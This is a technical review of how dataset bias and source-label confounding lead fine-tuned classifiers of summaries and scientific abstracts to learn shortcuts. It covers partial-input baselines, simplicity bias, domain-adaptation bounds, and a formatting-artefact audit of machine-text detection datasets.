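# Dataset bias in fine-tuned classifiers of summaries and abstracts, and its effect on new data

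## Fine-tuned classifiers, summary data and dataset bias

A text classifier gives each text one label from a fixed list. Researchers usually build one by fine-tuning, which means taking a language model already trained on large amounts of general text and training it further on labelled examples of a single task. Dataset bias is a pattern that predicts the label in those examples but is not part of the task. In *SynSciPass*, Rosati (2022) fine-tuned a detector of machine-written scientific text that reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy, here from 0 to 100) of 99.6 on its own dataset, DAGPap22, but 31.4 on a second dataset of scientific passages.

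### How a fine-tuned classifier works

The language model is usually an encoder, a neural network that turns text into vectors. This approach goes back to *BERT* by Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), who added one output layer to a pretrained encoder and got the best results of the time on eleven language tasks. In this kind of pretraining, the network learns to predict a hidden 15% of the words in a passage from the context on both sides.

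*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) sets out what happens when such a model classifies a text. The software puts a special marker in front of the text and passes the whole sequence through the encoder's layers. The marker's final vector, h, then stands for the entire input. A classification head, in the simplest case one linear layer with weights W and b, turns h into a score for each label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

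p(y | x) = softmax(Wh + b)

Fine-tuning adjusts W and b, and usually the encoder's weights, until the average loss on the labelled examples is low. That loss has no term to separate cues that belong to the task from those specific to the dataset.

The main alternative to fine-tuning a classifier is prompting a large general model. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) found that, on four sentiment and topic benchmarks, prompted models did worse than fine-tuned encoders or only marginally better, at up to a hundred times the cost. Small models compare less well at checking facts against a document. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) got the best results from OpenAI's o1 with a few worked examples in the prompt, while MiniCheck 7B, a fine-tuned checker, fell well behind on items that needed several steps of reasoning. They still want small checkers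 because running a large model on every output is impractical. In *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) describe fine-tuned models as the state of the art for detecting machine-written text, but in their own comparison Fast-DetectGPT, which needs no fine-tuning, beat a fine-tuned model on all ten sets of scientific documents.

To test a classifier, developers normally shuffle one dataset and hold part of it back. Rosati trained on 80% of SynSciPass, validated on 10% and tested on the remaining 10%. Shuffling puts texts of the same origin in both the training and test data, so the test data are in-distribution. A bias in the training data is then also in the test data, with the same link to the label, and a classifier that relies on it scores higher on the test. Only out-of-distribution data, such as another dataset for the same task,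 can show whether a classifier relies on the bias.

### Two tasks on summary data

Faithfulness checking tests whether a document supports its summary. The instructions in *Averaging Bias* (2026) allow paraphrase but count a summary sentence as faithful only if the document directly supports, or trivially entails, every factual claim in it. For example, if a news article reads, "The council voted on Tuesday to postpone its plan to close the Elm Street library," the summary "The council voted on Tuesday to close the Elm Street library" is unfaithful, even though every word in it also occurs in the article. Researchers often test checkers on SummaC, which *Rating Roulette* (2025) describes as a benchmark that combines six datasets into a single task of classifying summaries as consistent or inconsistent.

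Machine-text detection classifies a single text as written by a person or a language model, without comparing it to any other document. Suppose a paper on nitrate in a lowland river has two abstracts. A person wrote the one that begins "We sampled 14 sites monthly for three years; nitrate peaked in January." A model wrote the one that begins "This study explores the complex seasonal dynamics of nitrate, highlighting the need for integrated management." The first is labeled human and the second machine, whether or not either describes the river accurately.

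Some properties of summaries and abstracts make dataset bias likely. They are short, with Rosati's passages averaging 142 tokens, and in so little text a small habit of formatting or phrasing can strongly affect a detector's prediction. In faithfulness checking, the evidence is in a much longer document, and a classifier can more easily predict the label by looking only at the summary, or by counting the words the summary shares with the document, than by finding the relevant passage.

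They also follow the conventions of an outlet or a discipline. CNN/DailyMail, a standard collection of news summaries, has more than 300,000 articles, and *SelfJudge* (2025) notes that all come from those two outlets. Outlets also differ in which part of an article they summarise. According to *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* by Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), 88.6% of reference summaries in New York Times data come from the first half of the article, compared with 71.7% in CNN/DailyMail.

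Finally, the examples of one class often come from a generator, as they must in machine-text detection. In faithfulness checking, generating examples saves time, because a person has to read a document to judge a summary of it. Seo and colleagues needed about four minutes per example for their hard cases. FactCC, an early checker, learned from labels that came from rules instead of annotators, and *Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (2026) describes it as weakly supervised. Any traces that the rules or the generator leave in the text then correlate with the label.

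### Two forms of source bias

"Source bias" can mean two things. In one, all the data come from a single source domain, such as one news site. The source is then constant and cannot predict the label, but the classifier learns cues that hold on that site and sees no examples from elsewhere that would correct them. Word overlap is a plausible example of such a cue. *Thomson* (2026) notes that summaries in XSum, a collection of one-sentence news summaries, are far more abstractive than those in CNN/DailyMail, which makes overlap with the article a weaker sign of faithfulness. A checker that learned to count shared words on CNN/DailyMail might therefore struggle on XSum. Li and colleagues treat such narrow data as normal in the field, where a training set typically comes from one source and contains one genre.

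In the other situation, the source differs between the classes. Positives come mostly from archive A and negatives mostly from archive B, so the source predicts the label, and so does any trace of the source in the text. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, formalise this source–label correlation. Let X be the text, Y the label and Z the source, with Z influencing both of the others. They call a change in P(Y | Z) between training and use a "provenance shift". For features of the text that have nothing to do with the label, written X⊥, the prediction splits into two factors (for a finite number of sources):

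P(Y | X⊥) = Σ_z P(Y | Z = z) · P(Z = z | X⊥)

The first factor is how often the label occurs in a source, and the second is how well the features identify that source. In an invented example, 90% of texts from A and 10% of texts from B are positive, and a certain pattern of line breaks indicates A with probability 0.95. A text with that pattern is then positive with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86. If the two percentages are swapped in new data, the pattern still indicates A, but the correct probability falls to 0.14. The classifier continues to output 0.86. Tan and colleagues consider a hospital that deliberately collected clinical notes mentioning drug abuse for the training set and later sends its ordinary notes. The classifier then predicts drug abuse too often.

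In the most extreme case, each label has its own source. *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data* (2026) reports something close to this in biology, with 16 gene labels that each came from only one of eight studies. Knowing the study removed 69% of the uncertainty about the label. In a two-class dataset with a separate source for each class, knowing the source would remove all the uncertainty, and testing on a held-out split of that dataset could not show whether a classifier had learned the task or only how to recognize the sources.

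Machine-text detection is close to this extreme because its labels describe where a text came from. Voznyuk and Grabovoy point out that human documents usually keep the formatting of their source files, while machine documents arrive from an API as clean blocks of text. This formatting difference is an artefact, but they accept differences in style between human and machine prose as legitimate signal, since a detector is supposed to find them. They warn that even genuine stylistic cues can reverse in another setting.

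The term "single-source training set" covers a dataset with one source overall and also a dataset in which one class has only one source, so it is worth checking which of these a given paper means. General machine-learning research draws a related line. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, write p for the training distribution and q for the test distribution, and look at features z that do not determine the label. Features that occur in only one of the two distributions form a set S; features that occur in both form a set T. They then define

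D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z)·q(z)) Σ_y |p(y | z) − q(y | z)| dz

Diversity shift measures how much is new. Correlation shift measures how far the link between familiar features and the label has changed, giving little weight to features that are rare in either distribution. Both lie between 0 and 1. They correspond only loosely to the two forms of source bias. For example, moving from one news site to another causes diversity shift because it brings new vocabulary, but it can also cause correlation shift by weakening a cue that both sites have, such as word overlap.

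The kind of shift affects which remedies work. On image data, Ye and colleagues found that most algorithms for out-of-distribution generalisation beat standard training on at most one of the two kinds. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained over 10,000 models on 12 datasets of images, general text and clinical notes, and found that existing methods help with some types of shift and not others. Neither group used summary data.

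### Label noise and ordinary difficulty

A low score on new data can have causes other than bias, such as label noise (wrong or debatable labels). Seo and colleagues searched for label noise in 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking datasets, which included news summaries. Four large models judged every example, three model judges screened the cases where a verdict differed from the human label, and people inspected the 344 that remained. They found 117 wrong labels (6.7%) and 159 ambiguous examples (9.1%). In one ambiguous example, the right label depended on whether the reader knows that "Red Devils" means Manchester United. These are minimum figures, because people did not check examples where all four models agreed with the human label.

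Random labelling errors lower a classifier's score on its original dataset, whereas bias raises it. Labelling errors can also create bias when those in one source run in the same direction. In the CNN/DailyMail portion of Seo and colleagues' data, correcting labels and removing ambiguous cases raised the number of supported examples from 47 to 62 and cut the unsupported ones from 47 to 21. In the XSum portion, the supported examples fell from 50 to 42. A checker trained on the pooled, uncorrected sets would have learned to be too strict with CNN/DailyMail summaries.

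The other cause is that the new dataset may simply be harder. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, illustrate this with a model that scores 90 on its own domain A and 75 on each of two others, B and C. The source drop is 15 points both times. But suppose a model trained on B scores 80 on B, and a model trained on C scores only 70 on C. Measured against those scores, the first model has a target drop of 5 points on B and a gain of 5 on C, so it transfers to C perfectly well. In general

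source drop = target drop + (source in-domain score − target in-domain score)

and across more than 14,000 domain shifts they found that the last term, the difference in difficulty, often explained a large source drop. A claim about dataset bias is therefore much stronger if someone has also trained a classifier on the target data. Even that comparison can mislead, because the target dataset may have a shortcut of its own, which would inflate its in-domain score and make the target drop look too large.

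### Measures

Precision is the share of texts the classifier labels positive that really are positive. Recall is the share of real positives that the classifier finds. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R), and ignores correctly labelled negatives. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class, so a classifier cannot do well by neglecting one class.

These metrics, unlike AUROC, depend on a threshold, the score above which the classifier labels a text positive. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, with ties counting half. A detector can keep a high AUROC on new data but have a poor F1 if all its scores have shifted to one side of the old threshold. This is a milder failure than losing the ability to rank texts.

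The main worry with detectors is false accusations, so researchers often report the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate. They set the threshold so that it flags, say, 1% of human texts, and report the share of machine texts it flags. A threshold that flags 1% of one archive of human texts may flag far more of another.

Worst-group accuracy is the most direct measure of a shortcut. *Mind the GAP* (2024) defines it as the lowest accuracy across the groups in the test data. With two labels and two sources, there are four groups, one for each combination of label and source. Suppose 450 positives come from source A and 50 from source B, while 450 negatives come from B and 50 from A. A classifier that predicts the label from the source alone has an accuracy of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.90, but its worst-group accuracy is 0. The measure needs examples in every group, so it can't reveal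 the shortcut when each class comes from a different source. Yang and colleagues add that it trades off against other measures users care about, such as precision on the worst class.

All of these numbers need a floor for comparison. Consider a classifier that labels everything positive, on data where a share π of the texts is positive. Its precision is π and its recall is 1, so

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

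On balanced data π is 0.5 and F1 is 1 / 1.5, or about 0.67. The F1 of the negative class is 0, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.33.

| Measure | Value without any skill, balanced data |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.50 |
| F1, everything labelled positive | 0.67 |
| Macro-F1, everything given one label | 0.33 |
| AUROC | 0.50 |
| True-positive rate at 1% false positives, random scores | 0.01 |
| Worst-group accuracy, everything given one label | 0 |

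Published results match these values. On 2,000 passages, half of them machine translations, one of Rosati's detectors had a precision of 50.0, a recall of 99.1 and an F1 of 66.5, which means it flagged nearly every passage. Voznyuk and Grabovoy report an out-of-domain macro-F1 of 0.33 for detectors trained on data with formatting artefacts.

The F1 of a classifier that labels every passage as machine-written depends on the class balance. Only 9.5% of the passages in SynSciPass are machine-written, so this classifier would get an F1 of 17% there. If the test split kept that proportion, the detector that scored 31.4% was poor but still better than this baseline.

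### Partial-input baselines

A partial-input baseline is a classifier that sees too little of the input to do the task, so a high score reveals a bias. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the method, which is to cut every training and test example down to a chosen part of the input, train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set, and test it on the reduced test set. For faithfulness checking, the natural part to keep is the summary without its document. For machine-text detection, where there is only one text, Voznyuk and Grabovoy use 27 surface features, such as the rates of line breaks and punctuation, that exclude the words themselves.

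The best-known example comes from natural language inference, a task closely related to faithfulness checking. The model decides whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. On the SNLI dataset, Feng and colleagues got 88.3% accuracy with both sentences and 70.1% with the hypothesis alone. Guessing among the three labels would give about 33%.

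A dataset can be biased even if a baseline that sees only part of the input scores low on it. Feng and colleagues showed this by hiding the label in a pair of code words, one in each sentence, chosen so that neither word gave the answer without the other. Any baseline that saw a single sentence could not detect the pattern, while a model that saw both could read off every label. Real data had a weaker version of the same problem. Adding just the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised accuracy to 74.6% and solved 15% of the examples that had looked hard.

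A high score from a partial-input model can reveal artefacts in the data, but it doesn't show whether a classifier given the full input relies on them. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022), researchers edited the context of inference examples so that partial-input models would fail. Models given the full input still got most of these examples right, even though they had been trained on data with known artefacts.

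## Why standard training learns the bias

A bias in the data does harm only if the classifier learns to use it. Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation, minimises the average loss over all training examples.

With unlimited data, the classifier that minimizes the usual log loss outputs P(y | x) for the training data. That probability depends on every feature that helps predict the label, whatever the reason it helps. If a pattern of line breaks adds information about the label, a classifier that uses it has a lower loss than one that ignores it, so training moves towards using it.

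### How the source enters the prediction

In Tan and colleagues' factorisation, a prediction from label-irrelevant features X⊥ combines the label rate in each source, P(Y | Z), with the probability of that source given the features, P(Z | X⊥). In the general law of total probability, the first factor is P(Y | Z, X⊥). Here it reduces to P(Y | Z) because X⊥ is linked to the label only through the source, so it adds no information about the label once the source is known.

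The share of positives within each source depends on how the dataset was assembled, and this is what changes at test time. It can change even when the overall share of positives and the mix of sources stay the same.

A better encoder does not help, because the more precisely it identifies the source, the more closely its predictions follow the old label rates, and the more confident its errors become when those rates change. But if every source has the same label rate, the sum equals P(Y) for every text, and even obvious traces of the source do not help predict the label. Tan and colleagues found that models trained the standard way relied on source traces in all three of their multi-source text datasets.

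### A worked example

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of positive and negative texts, and each text offers two cues. The source agrees with the label in 80% of texts and a content cue agrees in 75%. Given the label, the two cues err independently. The weight of evidence in each is its log-odds:

source: ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39

content: ln(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10

The best possible classifier adds the log-odds of the two cues, counting each for or against the positive label. When the cues agree, the total is 2.48, which gives the label they favor a probability of 0.92. When they conflict, the source outweighs the other cue by 0.29, which gives the source's label a probability of 0.57. The predicted label therefore always matches the source. If the correlation reverses, so that the source agrees with the label in only 20% of new texts, the classifier's accuracy on those texts is also 20%.

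| Cues that match the label | Share of training data | Share after reversal | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.60 | 0.15 | Right |
| Source only | 0.20 | 0.05 | Right |
| Content only | 0.15 | 0.60 | Wrong |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.20 | Wrong |

After the reversal, the two-cue classifier's accuracy falls from 80% to 20%. A classifier that used only the content cue would score 75% both times, but standard training would not select it, because its average log loss on the training data is 0.56, compared with 0.42 for the two-cue classifier. The two-cue classifier's loss rises to 1.06 on the reversed data, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving every text a probability of one half. A held-out split of the original dataset would not reveal this problem, because the source and label still agree 80% of the time there and the two-cue classifier scores five points higher than the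 content-only one. The two-cue classifier is also more accurate on new data as long as that agreement stays above 75%.

Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, ran a closely similar experiment, classifying Amazon book reviews as helpful or unhelpful. They flipped 20% of the labels at random, which limits how accurately a review's content can predict its label. Then they inserted a token tied to one of the classes before function words such as "the". The token matched the label in 70% of one half of the training data and 90% of the other. A classifier trained in the standard way on both halves together had an accuracy of 0.81 on similar data and 0.12 on reviews where the token always indicated the wrong label. On news articles with four topics, accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.42. They trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen encoder, so a fully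 fine-tuned classifier might give different figures.

### When all the data come from one source

With a single news site, Z has one value and the factorisation reduces to P(Y), so the risk comes from cues that hold only on that site. Suppose the site's summarisation software often miscopies numbers, so that most summaries containing a number are unfaithful. "Contains a number" and "contradicts the article" then both predict the label. Another site may use software that copies numbers correctly, but the training set has no examples from it.

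More data from the first site cannot settle which cue will last, and neither can a cleverer algorithm. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove this for a more favourable case, in which the data do come from several environments (sources or conditions) but nobody has recorded which example came from which. Their illustration has two binary features. In the pooled data, X₁ agrees with the label 75% of the time and X₂ 85% of the time. Two different processes produce exactly these data:

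- X₁ is the stable feature and agrees with the label 75% of the time everywhere, while X₂ agrees 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
- X₂ is the stable feature and agrees 85% of the time everywhere, while X₁ agrees 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

Both cases give the same probability for every combination of X₁, X₂ and Y. For instance, both features match the label in 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% of examples in each case. An algorithm given only the pooled examples must treat the two cases alike, so the features it relies on will be wrong for at least one of them. Lin and colleagues' theorem shows that for any pooled distribution of inputs and labels, some other process generates the same data but has different stable features.

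They also tested this on images of handwritten digits, with shape as X₁ and colour as X₂. When shape was the stable feature and the link between colour and label reversed at test time, accuracy under standard training fell from 86.4% to 14.5%. When colour was the stable feature and the link between shape and label reversed, accuracy held at 80.1%. The classifier relied on colour in both cases, which was correct only in the second. EIIL, a method that tries to infer the missing environments from a biased model, had the opposite result, with 67.2% in the first case and 17.8% in the second, because its built-in assumption about which feature is spurious fit only the first.

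Data from a single site are even less useful because they contain no variation between environments. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) quantify this variation in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, using a linear model with Gaussian data. They define γ as how far the average value of the spurious features differs between environments when the stable features are held fixed. With only one environment, γ is zero, and the stable features can be impossible to identify even with unlimited data. When γ is above zero and the environments differ in every spurious direction, the number of examples needed scales with 1/γ², so halving γ quadruples it. Two very different news sites could therefore be more useful than ten that share a publisher and a house style.

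When a spurious feature and a relevant one predict the labels equally well, choosing between them requires information from outside the labelled texts. A developer may know that line breaks have no bearing on faithfulness, or may have a second source of data, or a record, such as the date of each text, that separates texts produced under different conditions. Lin and colleagues show that such a record is enough only if certain requirements are met, chiefly that it divides the data into groups in which the spurious features behave differently.

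### A bound on the error in new data

Learning theory offers a guarantee for classifiers that move from one distribution to another. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a training distribution S, a target distribution T and a class H of possible classifiers. For every classifier h in H, leaving aside the error from finite samples,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

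The left side is the error on the target data. The first term on the right is the error on the training distribution. Training reduces this error, and a held-out test estimates it.

The second term measures how much the unlabelled texts in S and T differ, based on how often classifiers in H disagree with each other. Any two of these classifiers disagree at some rate on S and at some rate on T. The divergence d is twice the largest gap between these two rates over all pairs of classifiers, so ½d lies between 0 and 1.

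The third term, λ, is the smallest total of training error and target error that any single classifier in H can achieve. It is small if some classifier does well on both distributions.

The proof compares h with this best joint classifier, h*. On the target data, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on T exceeds the rate on S by at most ½d, and on S they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Adding up these errors gives the bound. With m′ unlabelled texts from each distribution, estimating d adds a further term

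4 √[(2D log(2m′) + log(2/δ)) / m′]

where D is the VC dimension of H, a measure of its flexibility, and the whole bound then holds with probability 1 − δ. For a large encoder D is so great that this term alone would exceed 1 on any realistic dataset.

Even with unlimited data, the bound can be uninformative. A simpler version of the divergence shows why. To compute it, one trains a classifier to tell the training texts from the new texts and takes 2 × (1 − the sum of its error rates on the two sets). Two archives with distinctive formatting are easy to separate, so the result is close to 2. The bound includes half the divergence, so this term alone is close to 1, and no classifier's error can exceed 1.

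The worked example exposes a more serious gap. The two cues agree with each other in 65% of the training texts and 35% of the reversed ones, so ½d is 0.30. The best joint classifier follows the content cue and errs on 25% of each distribution, so λ is 0.50. For the classifier that follows the source, the bound is

0.20 + 0.30 + 0.50 = 1.00

and its actual target error is 0.80. For the classifier that follows the content cue, the bound is 1.05 and the actual error 0.25. The divergence and λ are the same for every classifier, so the bound can rank them only by their training error. Here it puts the shortcut first.

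A developer also cannot measure λ without labels from the target data. Ben-David and colleagues state that when λ is large, training on S alone offers no hope of finding a good classifier for T. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an extreme example in which training and target points alternate along a line, separated by a tiny distance ξ. All the training points have label 0 and all the target points have label 1. A classifier that cuts the line at a threshold can barely tell the two sets apart, and no point has two labels. But the rule "always 0" is perfect on the training data and wrong on almost the whole target set. The paper proves that an algorithm with labelled training data and only unlabelled target data has no guarantee of success unless the divergence is small and some classifier does well on both distributions. Assuming that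 identical texts always have identical labels cannot replace either condition.

### Easy cues come first

The argument so far applies to the classifier with the lowest possible loss. Real training reduces the loss gradually and stops before reaching that minimum, so the cues a network learns early also matter. Neural networks tend to learn simple features before complex ones, which is known as simplicity bias.

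The preference for simple features can be extreme. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) used synthetic data in which one simple feature and several complex ones each predicted the label. Scrambling the simple feature cut the AUROC of trained networks to 0.5, while scrambling all the complex ones left it at 1.0. In an image version, each example combined a digit with a photograph of a car or truck, and the networks did not use the photograph. That result may depend partly on how one looks for features. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) examined the top-ranked components of networks on the same image task and found networks that do use the photograph. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) defined the effect rigorously and established it for networks with one hidden layer.

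*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how learning a shortcut displaces learning the real task. Each input is a list of d values, all +1 or −1. The label is fully determined by whether the first two values differ, and neither value predicts it alone. The third value is the shortcut, which matches the label in all but a fraction q of the examples. The remaining values are noise. A two-layer network learns from fresh batches of this data by stochastic gradient descent.

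Their theorem states that the network's accuracy tends to 100% on examples where the shortcut matches the label and to 0% on the rest as d grows. This happens with about as much data as the network would need to learn the real rule if the shortcut were absent. The proof follows the weights through training:

1. The shortcut correlates with the label by itself, so its weights receive a consistent push, proportional to ½ − q, and grow exponentially.
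2. The weights for the real rule also grow, but their initial push is smaller by a factor of about √d.
3. Once the shortcut classifies most examples correctly and by a wide margin, those examples contribute very little to further updates. The examples that contradict the shortcut are too few to make up for it, and the real rule stays unlearned.

This failure can't be predicted from the worked example, where the classifier learned to use the source because it was the more reliable cue. Here the real rule is always right and the shortcut is sometimes wrong, so the classifier with the lowest loss would use the rule, but training ends before the classifier learns it.

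The theorem's main assumption is that q is very small, shrinking faster than 1/log d. It also requires a wide network, small initial weights and large batches. For a fixed q, LaBonte and Muthukumar have simulations and an idealised analysis of a single neuron. In that analysis, the log-odds that the neuron gives to the shortcut settle at ln((1 − q)/q), which for q = 0.20 is the 1.39 of the worked example. The weight on the real rule then grows exponentially at a rate of

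2q(1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/q)

This is 0.44 when the shortcut is right 80% of the time and 0.09 when it is right 99% of the time, so learning is about five times slower in the second case. In their simulations with larger q, the network eventually classified both groups correctly, although some of its neurons still responded to the shortcut.

Ease and reliability can also trade off. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, assign a strength β_s to the spurious feature and β_c to the content feature, and let α be the share of examples where the spurious feature matches the label. In a linearised model of training, the spurious feature leads at first if

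β_s (2α − 1) > β_c

When the spurious feature agrees with the label in 80% of examples, the factor in brackets is 0.6, so the spurious feature must be more than 1.67 times as strong as the content feature to have more influence on the model's predictions. While it has more influence, examples that contradict it have a high loss, no matter how clear their content is.

All of these proofs concern small or simplified networks, and none covers a pretrained encoder that already represents both wording and formatting when fine-tuning begins. Only experiments can show which of the two is "simple" for such a model. However, the architecture offers no obvious protection. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites work on artificial Boolean tasks in which Transformers, such as BERT, had a simplicity bias strong enough to stop them learning from noisy data.

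More training data changes the balance, but not always for the better. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression. A classifier costs a fixed number of bits to describe, L, plus D extra bits for each of N examples because its predictions are imperfect. The total is L + N·D, and a learner that minimises it will switch from a shortcut to a more complex content rule when

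N > (L_content − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_content)

For example, if the content rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe but saves 0.1 bits per text, the switch comes at 20,000 texts. With still more data, a third solution can become worthwhile: inferring each text's environment from complex traces and using the label rate there. Marty and colleagues write this as Σ_e p(y | x, e) · p(e | x), which has the same form as the factorisation by source. Their experiments on coloured digits with added watermarks followed the predicted sequence. Adding data with the same source–label correlation can therefore stop a classifier from relying on a crude shortcut and later lead it to rely on a subtler one.

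### When the bias does little harm

If the content cue in the worked example were right 85% of the time, its log-odds would be 1.73 and it would outweigh the source whenever the two conflicted. Accuracy would be 85% both before and after the reversal, although the classifier's probabilities would be less reliable afterwards. Two weaker content cues can also outweigh the source together. If they are independent and each is right 75% of the time, the classifier follows them when they agree and follows the source when they disagree. Its accuracy is 86% on the original data and 64% after the reversal, which is worse than the 75% it would get by ignoring the source but much better than the drop to 20%.

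Grunenwald and colleagues saw the same dependence in text. As they flipped more labels, which weakened the content cues, classifiers trained the standard way relied more on the planted token. They also trained classifiers to tell two professions apart from short biographies. Gender matched the stereotype for the profession in 99% of one training set and 80% of another, and they fully reversed the pattern in the test data. Average accuracy was 28.3% for the five pairs of professions with the most similar biographies and 58.4% for the five most different pairs. It was 8.4% for attorney and paralegal, and 77.3% for rapper and paralegal. Similarity does not explain all of the variation, since accuracy was only 47.1% for DJ and nurse, a very different pair.

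This suggests that, for summary data, the risk of learning the bias is greatest when content cues are hard to extract, as in faithfulness checking. A classifier that sorts abstracts into physics and medicine has strong content cues throughout the text, so cues about the source help it less.

Some stylistic cues are part of the task, and removing them lowers accuracy. Grunenwald and colleagues inserted actors' names into film reviews, pairing Morgan Freeman with praise and Adam Sandler with criticism. They then used invariant risk minimisation, which penalises cues whose predictive value varies between training sets. A strong penalty made the classifier much less sensitive to the names, but its accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 0.759 to 0.716.

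In machine-text detection, features that indicate the label are harder to separate from those that indicate the source, because the phrases a language model tends to use indicate both. Tan and colleagues concede that separating them may be impossible in text. These phrases are legitimate evidence that a particular generator produced a text, but a detector trained only on that generator has no data to show whether other generators tend to use them too.

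## Audits of datasets of machine-written abstracts

Developers can audit a dataset for shortcuts before they train a detector on it. A shortcut is a feature that lets a classifier separate the dataset's classes without doing the task, which in machine-text detection means without analyzing the prose. A partial-input baseline is one way to find shortcuts.

Another way to audit a dataset is to ask a language model how its classes differ. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, showed GPT-3 five texts from each class, asked how the classes differed, and had a second model check each answer on 400 pairs of texts. On 76% of 54 classification datasets, one of the system's top five descriptions was close to one written by a person. Its descriptions also identified that SUBJ, which several research groups had used to test whether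 models can spot subjective sentences, contrasts film reviews with plot summaries. Such descriptions are unlikely to mention a double space, though. The most detailed audit of machine-written abstracts started from a list of surface features instead.

### The surface probe

Voznyuk and Grabovoy audited ten subsets of scientific documents from six published resources. They kept only machine texts that a model wrote from scratch, given a title or prompt, because a rewritten human text stays closer to human writing. Six of the subsets are the arXiv abstracts and the peer reviews from M4 and from two detection contests derived from it, SemEval-2024 Task 8 and the later COLING-2025 Task 1, which added newer generators. The other four are paper introductions from IDMGSP, computer science and physics abstracts from GPABench2, and computer science abstracts from CHEAT.

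Voznyuk and Grabovoy's probe, a partial-input baseline, is a logistic regression on 27 surface features. These cover the length of the text and its sentences, the length and variety of its words, the rates of punctuation marks, digits and capitals, and four aspects of formatting (newlines, runs of whitespace, curly quotes and em dashes). They ran the probe on balanced samples with five-fold cross-validation, then again on normalised text, in which they had replaced every newline and run of whitespace with one space and every curly quote and long dash with its plain equivalent. For comparison, they also trained a logistic regression on the frequencies of single words and word pairs.

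| Subset | Probe, macro-F1 | Probe after normalising | Formatting features only, AUROC | Word frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemEval arXiv | 0.997 | 0.729 | 0.997 | 0.880 |
| M4 arXiv | 0.995 | 0.746 | 0.996 | 0.917 |
| COLING arXiv | 0.951 | 0.752 | 0.943 | 0.916 |
| M4 reviews | 0.959 | 0.954 | 0.822 | 0.998 |
| SemEval reviews | 0.941 | 0.914 | 0.709 | 0.947 |
| COLING reviews | 0.854 | 0.839 | 0.708 | 0.967 |
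| IDMGSP | 0.907 | 0.888 | 0.785 | 0.961 |
| GPABench2 computer science | 0.940 | 0.938 | 0.547 | 0.999 |
| GPABench2 physics | 0.935 | 0.934 | 0.524 | 0.999 |
| CHEAT | 0.833 | 0.831 | 0.519 | 0.992 |

The probe scored between 0.833 and 0.997. On the arXiv subsets it beat all three baseline detectors, the best of which reached 0.868. Voznyuk and Grabovoy also compare it with the contest winners, which had an accuracy of 0.975 at SemEval and a macro-F1 of 0.831 at COLING. That comparison is looser because, as Dugan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *GenAI Content Detection Task 3*, both contests held back many domains and generators for the final test, whereas the probe was trained and tested on the same subset.

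Normalising lowered the probe's score by 0.20 to 0.27 on the arXiv subsets and by at most 0.03 elsewhere. Formatting also differs between the classes in the peer reviews and IDMGSP, but other features there carry much the same information. Document length separates the classes well only in IDMGSP and the M4 reviews, where the median length is 2,173 tokens for human reviews and 1,026 for machine reviews.

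### Line wrapping and double spaces

The formatting difference in the arXiv subsets came about in a few ordinary steps:

1. The collectors of the human abstracts kept the line breaks of the source. The median line is 76 characters long, which suggests the old 80-column limit for plain text.
2. The machine abstracts came straight from an API in long blocks, with a median line of about 480 characters.
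3. Nobody converted the two classes to a common format before release. In M4 and SemEval, every human abstract contains a double space, compared with 2.2% and 2.0% of the machine abstracts.
4. SemEval took over M4's human texts, and COLING built on SemEval's data.

The rule "a text with a double space is human" makes no mistakes on SemEval's human abstracts and misclassifies about 2% of the machine ones, for an accuracy of about 99%. The presence of a newline is a much weaker cue. Because 66.3% of the machine abstracts have at least one, a rule based on it would be right about 67% of the time on balanced data. The frequency of newlines is more informative than their presence.

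The COLING version removed the difference in double spaces (found in 4.3% of human and 6.8% of machine abstracts) but not the difference in line breaks (90.6% and 26.3%). Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, found a similar difference across the whole COLING dataset. They counted each block of text between newlines as a paragraph, and human texts averaged 7.1 paragraphs while machine texts averaged 3.8. These averages include essays, news and other genres, so wrapped abstracts may account for only part of the gap.

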